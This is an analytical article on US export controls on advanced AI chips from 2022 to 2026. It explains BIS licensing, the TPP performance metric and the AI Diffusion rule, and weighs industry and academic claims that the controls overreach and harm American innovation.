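# The Criticism That Security Controls on AI Chips Overreach and Restrict Innovation

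## AI chip controls and the charge of overreach

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy advanced AI chips, the processors that carry out the many parallel calculations behind modern AI models. The restrictions are export controls, which forbid sending listed items abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them, and China is their main target. Members of Congress have also proposed tracking chips after sale, for example through the Chip Security Act, a bill to verify the location of exported chips. Officials have considered legal duties for developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computation. Chip companies, trade groups and some researchers object that such measures go further than security requires and weaken the American firms and laboratories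 they are meant to protect.

### Why chips became a security matter

AI developers need data, skilled people, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Researchers publish their algorithms, engineers change employers, and anyone with access to a trained model can copy it like any other file. Chips are harder to move unseen because they pass through a factory and a port and end up in a building with a large power supply. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at up to 700 watts, and developers of the largest models run many thousands of such chips together.

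Few firms can make an advanced AI chip. The University of Tübingen's *H100* (2026), a guide for users of the university's computing cluster, lists the chip as having 80 billion transistors and using a manufacturing process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes it for Nvidia. TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A government with influence over a handful of companies can therefore affect the supply of compute everywhere.

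Washington set out its reasons for using that influence in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that first put AI chips on the control list. BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. BIS also argued that China's "military-civil fusion", a policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, makes it hard to tell which goods will serve a military end. The agency made this argument about Americans who support Chinese chip production, but the same reasoning favours requiring licences for a whole country over restricting a list of military buyers. Much of the later dispute is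 about this step from military-civil fusion to countrywide controls, which someone can reject while accepting everything BIS wrote about weapons.

### From list to licence

Congress gave these export control powers to the Secretary of Commerce in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is now in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. The Act requires the Secretary to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy.

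BIS describes the products it controls in the Commerce Control List, where code 3A090 covers AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. An exporter compares the product with the description and then looks up the destination. If the product needs a licence for that destination and no exception applies, the exporter has to apply for one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* regulations set out how the bureau (BIS) handles export license applications. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS checks the classification, asks for missing documents, and either decides the case itself or refers it to other departments. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that gives no reasoned recommendation in that time is treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating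 Committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a higher committee, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, but that excludes time BIS spends waiting for the applicant's answers, a check on the buyer, or assurances from a foreign government, so an exporter can wait much longer.

When BIS intends to deny a license application, it has five days to notify the applicant. The notice gives the legal basis and, as far as security allows, the specific reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond and, if the denial becomes final, 45 days to appeal.

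The reviewers' starting assumption matters as much as the timetable. Under a "presumption of approval", they grant the licence unless there is a reason to refuse it. Under "case-by-case review", they start with no presumption either way. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. The 2022 rule set this last policy for most AI-chip applications for China, so for most sellers the licence requirement works much like a ban.

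US export controls that covered only goods shipped from the United States would miss many AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made AI chip falls under US law if it meets two conditions. The chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The seller must also know that the chip is going to a restricted destination or to a company headquartered in one. For example, if a European firm designs an advanced chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it on American tools, and the Singapore branch of a Chinese company orders it, the sale needs a US licence even though no party to it is American.

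BIS also restricts exports to specific foreign organisations by naming them on the Entity List, which means controlled goods may not go to them without a licence. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how the list expanded from organisations involved in weapons of mass destruction in 1997 to those whose activities are contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, a much looser test. BIS listed the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, days before prosecutors charged it with stealing trade secrets from the American memory company Micron. It listed the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019 for violating sanctions on Iran. The 2022 rule widened the licence requirements for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list.

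### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips to control, BIS needs a number. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined it in the October 2023 rule as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count each of these as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the inputs. Multiplying by it puts chips that process short numbers quickly on the same scale as chips that process long numbers slowly.

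For the H100, Nvidia's datasheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, with an asterisk. As the University of Tübingen explains, the asterisk means "with sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips zeros, and the speed without it is half. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same score (989.5 × 16). The October 2023 rule controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's score is more than three times that threshold. Overlooking the asterisk would double the score to 31,664. That error would also matter under later rules, because in January 2026 BIS eased its policy for chips below 21,000.

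If the rules limited only total processing performance (TPP), a designer could sell smaller chips, each just under 4,800, for customers to connect in larger numbers. BIS therefore added "performance density", which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density reaches 5.92. For certain chips just below the limits, an exporter can notify the government, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing* (2023). Consumer chips, such as those in most gaming computers, are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

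### October 2022 to December 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS puts AI chips on the control list and presumes denial for most sales to China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS adds performance density, stops counting the speed of a chip's links to other chips, and extends the licence requirement to more countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) bring more chipmaking equipment, and the fast memory that AI chips use, under control.
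- January 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security issues the AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world.
- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia built to fit the 2023 limits.
- May 2025: The Trump administration withdraws the AI Diffusion rule.
- August 2025: The government lets H20 sales resume in return for a share of the revenue.
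- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its stronger H200 to China for a 25% fee to the government, as a legal briefing on JD Supra recounts.
- 15 January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption of denial with conditional case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips.
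- July 2026: Senator Jim Banks secures a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on AI chip exports, in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).
- By mid-October 2026: The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee have each passed a version of that defence bill, whose Asia provisions Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compare.
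- 3 December 2026: Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testifies on chip exports and smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee.

The rules have changed, so an objection to the 2023 rule may not apply to the 2026 one. By then, some officials had adopted part of the critics' argument. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 decision in a bureau statement, saying that controlled sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

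### Who "Silicon Valley" is

The January 2026 rule affects American technology companies differently, so it is misleading to attribute the criticism to Silicon Valley as a single party, as news coverage often does. Before selling to China, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. These conditions limit Nvidia's sales, but in effect they give priority to American cloud companies, which buy chips in bulk and rent out their use.

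In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) gave the chip designer's position in its most conciliatory form, telling senators that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, and that open models matter for the freedom to innovate. An AI laboratory with Chinese competitors could endorse American priority and still want far fewer chips to go abroad, since each chip sold to a rival adds to that rival's compute. The same laboratory may resist rules on large training runs, which would restrict the laboratory but not Nvidia's exports. Cloud companies face scrutiny over remote access. In 2023 BIS asked for comments on the risk that customers rent computing power they could not lawfully buy, and the 2026 rule requires applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places.

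Start-ups seldom export chips. They rent compute, often build on models that others have released, and worry more about prices and paperwork. BIS estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes to fill in, but the form is a small part of the work. One commenter on the 2022 rule counted tens of millions of components, software items and technologies that companies would have to analyse or mark. A large company can spread that work over a compliance department.

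Universities face a different problem because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The 2022 rule exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirement for AI chips, and a year later BIS asked the public how it should treat them. Export controls can also affect research partnerships, since 235 of the 732 Chinese organisations that Crosignani and colleagues found on the Entity List and two related BIS lists were universities and other institutions.

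### Three meanings of "overreach"

Critics use the word for complaints about legality, breadth and cost, and evidence for one of these may do nothing for the others.

The complaint about legality is that the government has exceeded its authority or denied companies a fair procedure. Evidence for it could include a court ruling against a rule, a statute that forbids what BIS did, or a pattern of refusals without reasons. The government seems to be on secure legal ground with the core rules. The 2018 Act lets BIS list items and demand licences, and it exempts the agency from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments first. Companies protested in 2022 that BIS had consulted too little, and one commenter thought the agency was not ready to explain its own rule. BIS answered that it had consulted its technical advisory committees and that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers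 stockpile. Because Congress had already waived the procedure, this dispute is about good practice rather than legality. The Act also puts most BIS decisions beyond ordinary judicial review, so the lack of court defeats is weak evidence that the rules are lawful.

The legal basis for the 25% fee is more doubtful. The 2018 Act bars fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the government raised import tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds. That month, BIS also required a laboratory in the United States to test China-bound chips before export. Chips shipped from Taiwan to China must therefore pass through the United States and incur the tariff. If a court treated this arrangement as a charge on exports, the ruling would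 be critics' best legal evidence of overreach.

The charge of breadth is that the rules cover more chips, buyers or countries than the threat requires. To support it, a critic must identify blocked sales that had no military value, or a narrower rule that would have stopped the same diversion. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule shut out basic American products and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Another commenter predicted that firms unable to follow the rule would "over-comply" and give up lawful trade. Entity List data offer some support for that prediction. Crosignani and colleagues found that after BIS listed a Chinese customer, its American suppliers became more likely to drop other Chinese customers as well, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on. But narrower rules have failed in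 some cases. When BIS extended the controls in 2023, it cited reports of diversion through third countries, though it also exempted consumer chips. The strength of the criticism depends largely on how often civilian buyers pass chips, or the use of them, to the Chinese military, because if they rarely do, a country-wide rule mostly blocks harmless trade.

A rule can be lawful and well aimed and still do more harm than its security benefits justify. Officials cannot dismiss this complaint as purely commercial, because BIS cites the 2018 Act for the principle that national security depends on American leadership in science and technology, and the Act requires a yearly report to Congress on how controls affect that leadership. A control that cut deeply into American research could therefore fail on security grounds. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that Entity List additions cost the affected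 American suppliers $130 billion in market value, with lower revenue and employment, though they found no significant fall in capital spending. This is serious evidence of economic harm, but it concerns the listing of particular customers, mostly before the AI-chip rules, and a fall in share prices does not measure how much security the country gained. Measuring that would require knowing how far the controls delayed Chinese military AI. If American chip designers kept raising their sales and research budgets while Chinese developers ran short of compute, the complaint would be much weaker.

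## The 2025 AI Diffusion rule and the objections to it

BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May. Nvidia and Oracle both called it "overreach". The rule is a good test of that charge because BIS explained its aims at length and the objectors published their complaints. These documents can show how far officials meant to reach, for what reasons and by what procedure, but not how much damage the rule did, because its main duties never took effect and the companies' claims about lost business were mostly forecasts.

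### Caps for most of the world

Earlier rules required a licence for AI chips going to China and a limited set of other countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement worldwide, with exceptions for trade that officials did not want to stop. A buyer's access depended mostly on where its parent company was headquartered.

Companies from 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could keep buying chips at home without a licence or a limit. They only had to sign a certificate promising, for example, not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the group. The exemption depended on where the parent company was based, so a Swiss firm could not use it for a data centre in Germany. BIS kept its strict policy for Macau and the 22 arms-embargoed countries listed in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial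 Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, including China, Russia and Iran.

Every other country fell into a middle group, which took in Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia as well as most of Africa and Latin America. BIS gave each of these countries a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume approval until licensed sales reached the cap and refuse applications after that. One H100 scores 15,832, so in H100s the cap is:

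790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds the cap to 50,000 chips. A chip twice as powerful would have counted twice toward the cap, so a country buying newer models would have reached it at about 25,000. A government could have doubled its cap through an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

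Small orders and chips for two kinds of approved data centre, which BIS calls "validated end users", did not count against the cap but had their own limits.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–27 | About 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences after a government agreement | 1.58 billion TPP per country, 2025–27 | About 100,000 |
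| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per owner per year | About 1,700 |
| National approval | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal approval, for companies from the United States and the 18 allies | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country, 25% in the whole group | Depends on the company |

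The small-order exception applied only when an exporter sold directly to the chips' owner, such as a university, and not to a distributor. To get national approval, a company had to pass a security review by several departments. BIS deliberately set the limits for approved companies about 12 months behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. This is the clearest evidence in the document that officials wanted companies in the middle group, including those from friendly countries, to stay roughly a generation behind in training.

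Universal approval suited the large American cloud companies. One with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in Poland and up to 250,000 in the middle group as a whole, as long as it kept at least 500,000 in the United States. The rule also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models.

### Why officials went beyond China

BIS issued the rule partly to prevent diversion, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the chips could be exported without a licence. A list of embargoed countries does not stop such purchases, and if officials add each transit country only after discovering it, the chips have already gone.

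The bureau was also concerned about large clusters of chips, wherever they were. Its earlier rules aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from military users in China. By 2025 officials had concluded that the next generation of models would make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and that a thief would need to copy such a model only once. They therefore wanted the clusters that could train these models to be in places they trusted.

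The same officials also wanted American companies to sell chips abroad. The White House wrote that the world's AI should run "on American rails". *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025) quotes the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, on seeking "the right balance" between keeping frontier AI in the United States and allied countries and letting the rest of the world benefit. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds leverage over other governments as a third aim, alongside control and promotion. This third aim helps explain the double cap, which gave every government in the middle group a reason to negotiate.

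Some of the industry agreed. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, told the government that the framework could help the country "solidify and grow its global lead". Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so its interest was nearly the opposite of Nvidia's.

### What each critic wanted

Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "sweeping overreach" that would weaken American competitiveness without improving the country's security. The company proposed no amendments and looked forward to a return to the policies of the first Trump administration.

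The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, was more guarded. SIA (2025) complained that officials were rushing out a major change days before a presidential transition without meaningful industry input, and warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". It did not deny that the rule had a security purpose and offered to help work out another approach.

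Oracle, which rents out computing power, saw the rule as a regulation of cloud services. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, its executive vice president, Glueck (2025), accepted controls on modelling weapons of mass destruction and on developing frontier models. But Glueck argued that data centres large enough for frontier training use too much electricity to hide, so the government should find out who runs and uses those few sites and regulate only them. Glueck also pointed out that Portugal does not appear as a country of concern in either of the threat assessments BIS relied on. BIS could answer that it was worried about chips passing through such countries, not about Portugal itself. But BIS did not name the countries that chips had passed through in its explanation of the rule, so readers cannot check whether the middle group needed to be so large.

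Glueck was writing about a draft, eight days before the rule was published, and several of the complaints do not apply to the final text. The draft gave companies 60 days to comply, and BIS doubled that. Glueck asked whether replacing old chips would use up a country's cap, but under the published rule, chips that fail or that the owner resells stop counting. Glueck also called the small-order exception "almost meaningless" because of country caps, but the published exception has a separate limit for each owner and does not count towards those caps. That limit, 1,700 H100s a year, is very low for a company that fills data centres with tens of thousands of chips but generous for a hospital or a university, so Oracle's objection was fair for its own business but does not apply to most buyers.

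Oracle also disliked the security conditions for universal approval, which drew on a standard that the US government sets for its own sensitive data and that most commercial data centres do not meet. Microsoft, a larger cloud company, wanted to keep the conditions. Its *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, from February 2025, praised the requirement that chips go to secure and certified data centres and asked for more money to enforce it. It objected to the numerical caps and to the "Tier Two" status of countries such as Poland, where Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion. Microsoft may have been thinking of its rivals too, since a large company can meet a demanding standard more easily than a small one.

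Microsoft's version of the overreach charge is the hardest to dismiss because the company concedes so much. If every large shipment already goes to a secure site, a cap protects only against the risks that remain. BIS thought some danger of theft remained even with an approved owner in an allied country. But the caps also held back companies that nobody suspected of wrongdoing. To defend the caps, an official would have to argue that American security requires a Polish or Indian company to train smaller models than an American one, and many people who favour strict controls on China would not make that argument.

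### Secrecy and the law on procedure

According to Nvidia, officials had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review". But the industry knew the rule was coming. Oracle attacked the proposal by name on 19 December 2024 in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), and Dangor reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against it. The White House claimed to have engaged for ten months with industry, allies and members of Congress from both parties.

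That claim shows only that meetings took place. BIS did not publish a draft, and its account of developing the policy mentions government departments and unnamed technical experts but no companies. In NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), a letter to President Biden, the National Foreign Trade Council and five other trade groups objected that BIS had given no notice of a proposed rule and had not consulted industry or academia. So the companies knew about the rule in advance and had some chance to lobby, but they had no official text to comment on.

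The law did not entitle them to one. The 2018 Act, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually requires agencies to publish draft rules and take comments. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, described the same exemption under the previous export law. But that law, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000), also stated an intent that the public take part in export rules "to the extent practicable". The corresponding section of the 2018 Act has no such statement.

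In place of legislative review, the 2018 Act requires the President to notify one Senate and one House committee before amending the regulations and to explain why, but the committees do not have to approve the change. Nvidia offered no evidence that the President failed to give this notice, and the White House's mention of meetings with members of Congress does not prove that he gave it. Congress can also act afterwards. Dangor reports that the head of the Information Technology Industry Council, another of the six trade groups, asked Congress to overturn the rule if the new administration did not.

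As with the 2022 rule, the due-process complaint is persuasive only as a claim about good practice. BIS had issued that rule without a draft too, which contradicts the trade groups' description of the episode as an "unprecedented abandonment" of regulatory norms. The new rule allowed four months for compliance, although the groups wrote that the new rules demanded it immediately. During those months, BIS's *Redesigned Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) drew 67 public comments. The groups' better argument was that officials who were leaving within a week had written a complicated rule and would not be there to fix its mistakes.

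### Gaming computers

Nvidia also objected that the rule would control technology already available in "mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". As written, the worldwide licence requirement covered some of this hardware, since the most powerful gaming cards score above the 4,800 threshold.

However, in the same document BIS extended an existing exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, from a list of countries to any destination outside the embargoed group. The exception excludes powerful chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not gaming cards, so a shop in Warsaw could have gone on importing them without applying for a licence. If Finkle meant only that gaming cards and data-centre chips share much of their technology, he was right, but that does not show whether the rule would have restricted sales to consumers. Gaming cards are a weak example of the rule's breadth, and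 Nvidia would have done better to cite the caps on Poland and Switzerland.

### Would buyers have turned to China?

Oracle and Microsoft predicted that the middle group would buy from Chinese suppliers instead, and the Semiconductor Industry Association warned more generally about competitors. Whether these countries would have turned to other suppliers depends partly on how short of American chips they would have been. Under the rule, a country with enough approved companies would have had permission to buy all the chips it needed, despite the cap of 50,000 H100s. In India, for example, a single company with national approval could have installed another 320,000 by 2027. Several companies could have won approval in the same country, and American cloud providers could have added their own 7% shares.

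A buyer in the middle group would have had less certainty. Approval was at the government's discretion, and BIS set no caps for the years after 2027, although data centres run for much longer. Microsoft reported that customers in this group already worried about whether they could buy the capacity they would need. They had some reason to worry, because BIS counted exports against the caps from January 2025, four months before anyone had to comply. Such uncertainty can do damage before a rule takes effect. But Microsoft named no lost order, and we can't tell from its account how common the worry was.

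Buyers could have turned to China only if Chinese firms had enough good chips to sell, and the rule doesn't show whether they did. Glueck wrote that BIS had shrunk the global chip market for American firms by 80% and handed it to the Chinese. The post gives no calculation for that figure, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's exceptions. Countries under a cap could also still buy American chips up to that limit.

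### Withdrawal and replacement

The Trump administration argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The last argument is close to Microsoft's and the others to Nvidia's. The announcement contained no estimate of any of these harms. It also added guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, so officials were trying to discourage use of the Chinese alternative while removing what critics saw as a reason to choose it.

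Jeffrey Kessler told the bureau's enforcement staff to ignore the rule, and BIS promised a formal repeal. The repeal took another 18 months, during which the text stayed in the regulations unenforced. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever the company is. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips abroad without a licence until then, though officials dispute that a gap ever existed. The Diffusion rule had rewritten the paragraphs that held the older requirement, so an order not to enforce the new wording could well have left exporters unsure how much of the older requirement still applied.

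Commerce had said that a much simpler rule would follow, as Freifeld (2026) recalled for Reuters. The draft it sent to other departments in late February 2026 would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). In this respect it was broader than Biden's rule, which had let close allies buy freely. Under the draft, even those allies would have had to invest in American data centres before buying in large quantities, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, and an official told Freifeld that it "was always a draft".

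Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) notes that BIS finally repealed the Diffusion rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement, which restores the earlier licence requirements and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. In those five countries, qualifying buyers with an American parent company need no licence if the exporter reports the sale. The new rule also imposes a licence requirement on data centres that use controlled chips to provide "significant" compute to companies from China and other embargoed countries. Congress has taken up this kind of remote access separately in the Remote Access Security Act.

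Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the controversy over Jensen Huang, who briefly stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive that month. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. It took effect on the day of publication, and Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had not expected some of its provisions. The complaint that the Biden administration gave companies too little warning in January 2025 applies at least as strongly to this rule.

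### Must controls on compute keep growing?

In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that the United States cannot make controls on compute work without extending them to ever larger parts of the digital economy. Compute is useful to almost everyone and buyers can get it in several ways, so blocking one creates demand for another. The sequence of rules lends his argument some support. The United States imposed controls on China in 2022, extended them to smaller chips and foreign branches in 2023, and then issued a worldwide rule in 2025 and a rule on data centres in 2026. Each step required more people with no connection to the Chinese military to prove that they had none.

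BIS itself described controls on large clusters as "a logical extension" of its earlier ones. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly describes how a simple line around China became a framework for where chips may go and how their owners must secure them. The Trump administration's actions are stronger evidence for Mueller's argument than either source. Its officials condemned the worldwide rule, drafted one of their own within ten months, dropped it, and then extended the controls to data centres' customers. Because two administrations with such different views of regulation moved in the same direction, the pressure to expand controls probably comes from the task of controlling chips rather than from one party's preferences.

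The best reply is that controls can work without stopping every chip. If the aim is to deny China all advanced compute, Mueller is probably right, since no list of loopholes is ever complete. But officials may want only to make large quantities slow and expensive to obtain, in which case they can stop adding controls once the remaining leaks are small. The Diffusion rule had such stopping points in its 1,700-chip allowance and its exception for consumer hardware. Oracle's remark about electricity also supports the defenders, because if nobody can hide a very large cluster, a government can watch the large ones and leave everyone else alone. Some changes have also loosened or narrowed the controls. BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, and the November rule added only five countries, whereas the Diffusion rule had covered the world.

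Mueller's historical precedent is less persuasive. In the 1990s the United States treated cryptography as a weapon and tried to control its export, but backed off after businesses and civil society revolted. Mueller credits that retreat with a more secure internet and American leadership in the market. But anyone can copy encryption software, while very few factories can make an H100, so the comparison fits controls on model weights better than controls on chips.

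Renting is the difficult case for defenders of the controls. A Chinese company that rents compute in Malaysia never takes possession of a chip, so a government that wants to stop it must ask data centres about their customers. That turns a control on goods into a control on a service. How far this control reaches will depend on what BIS counts as "significant" compute. A high threshold would put the duty on a few large providers, whereas with a low one, much of what Mueller predicts would come true.

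Even then, the controls' expansion would count against them only if it did more harm than good. Mueller thinks it does, because AI is mostly a civilian technology, its development has no end point, and American firms lead by competing in open markets. Someone who believes a few years' lead in AI could decide a war may accept every step of the argument about expansion and still conclude that the controls should expand. Mueller also suspects that large American companies lobby for the controls to protect themselves from foreign competitors. The November rule's exemption for buyers with an American parent company is consistent with that suspicion, but also with the simpler explanation that officials find American companies easier to inspect and prosecute.

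## Economic estimates of lost sales and research spending

Whether the controls do more harm than good depends partly on their economic effects. Critics argue that a chip company barred from selling abroad earns less, spends less on research and ends up with worse chips a few years later, while foreign rivals take the sales and put the proceeds into their own research. If this happens on a large enough scale, a rule meant to protect the American lead will shorten it. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls the cost in lost sales the "export-control tax".

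Export controls sometimes affect sales outside China too. In June 2026 the Trump administration used them to shut off access to Anthropic's leading AI models, then withdrew the controls less than three weeks later. The order covered everyone who was not American, even people living in the United States, so in effect Anthropic had to turn the models off worldwide. Chip controls have never gone that far, and most of the economic research is about how losing Chinese customers affects American companies. There is good evidence that their revenue falls, but much weaker evidence that their research does.

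### The ITIF model

Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, put figures on the whole argument for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Long took 2024 as the starting point and worked out what would have happened if American chip companies had lost some or all of the Chinese market. Buyers in China bought $151.3 billion of chips that year, and American firms supplied 50.7% of them:

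$151.3 billion × 0.507 = $76.7 billion

American chip companies put 17.7% of their revenue into research and development. Long applied that share to the lost sales:

$76.7 billion × 0.177 = $13.6 billion

"Full decoupling", meaning no American chip sales to China, would have cut the industry's research budget from $56.2 billion to about $43 billion. Long repeated the calculation for three smaller losses in sales. The smallest represents Entity List controls, which Long assumed would cost American firms a tenth of their Chinese revenue.

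| Scenario | Chinese revenue lost | Sales lost | Research lost | Fall in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | 2.4% |
| Partial decoupling | 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | 6% |
| Considerable decoupling | 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 12% |
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | 24% |

The 24% is China's share of American chip companies' revenue, which was $318 billion worldwide. Long assumes that research spending falls in proportion to revenue, so a company that loses 24% of its sales would cut its research by 24%. Long did not estimate how companies react to losing sales, so the $14 billion figure depends on that assumption.

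Long estimates job losses in the same way. The industry employed about 345,000 people, or one for every $920,000 of revenue, so losing $76.7 billion in revenue would mean over 80,000 fewer jobs. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that each chip job supports 5.7 others, so almost 500,000 more jobs would be lost elsewhere in the economy.

The longer-term forecasts are less dramatic than the first-year figures. Five years after full decoupling, American firms would spend $57 billion a year on research instead of $72 billion, and after ten years $78 billion instead of $95 billion. So even in the worst case, research spending would return to its 2024 level within five years. The harm is slower growth, which matters if rivals grow faster. Long expects the American share of the world chip market to be 38% instead of 48% after five years of decoupling, and the Chinese share to be 7.5%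 instead of 6.3%.

Nearly all of Long's inputs come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members make the sales at stake, or from a report the association wrote with the Boston Consulting Group. That warrants some caution, but the sales figures are not the model's weak point.

### Testing the assumptions

The $77 billion covers every kind of chip, including memory for phones and sensors for cars. AI chips are logic chips, a category in which Long puts American sales to China at $26.3 billion. By the same method, a ban on all of those sales would have cut research spending by $4.7 billion, or 8%. AI chips are only part of that category, so a ban on them alone would have led to a smaller cut.

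The starting year biases the estimate in the opposite direction. By 2024 BIS had been restricting the best AI chips for two years, so the $26.3 billion leaves out whatever companies would have sold without those rules. A model that starts from 2024 can estimate only the cost of going further, not the cost of the existing controls. Long acknowledges this, calling full decoupling hypothetical and the actual controls limited. It is therefore a mistake to cite the $14 billion as the cost of current policy.

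Full decoupling may still be worth modelling. Long expects the US government to start with the most important products and gradually extend its controls to all chips, though so far it has extended them to AI chips, chipmaking tools and data centres, not car sensors. China could also cause decoupling. In 2023 the Chinese government banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure, and Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips to China. But sales lost to a Chinese ban are a cost of American controls only if China imposed the ban in retaliation for them.

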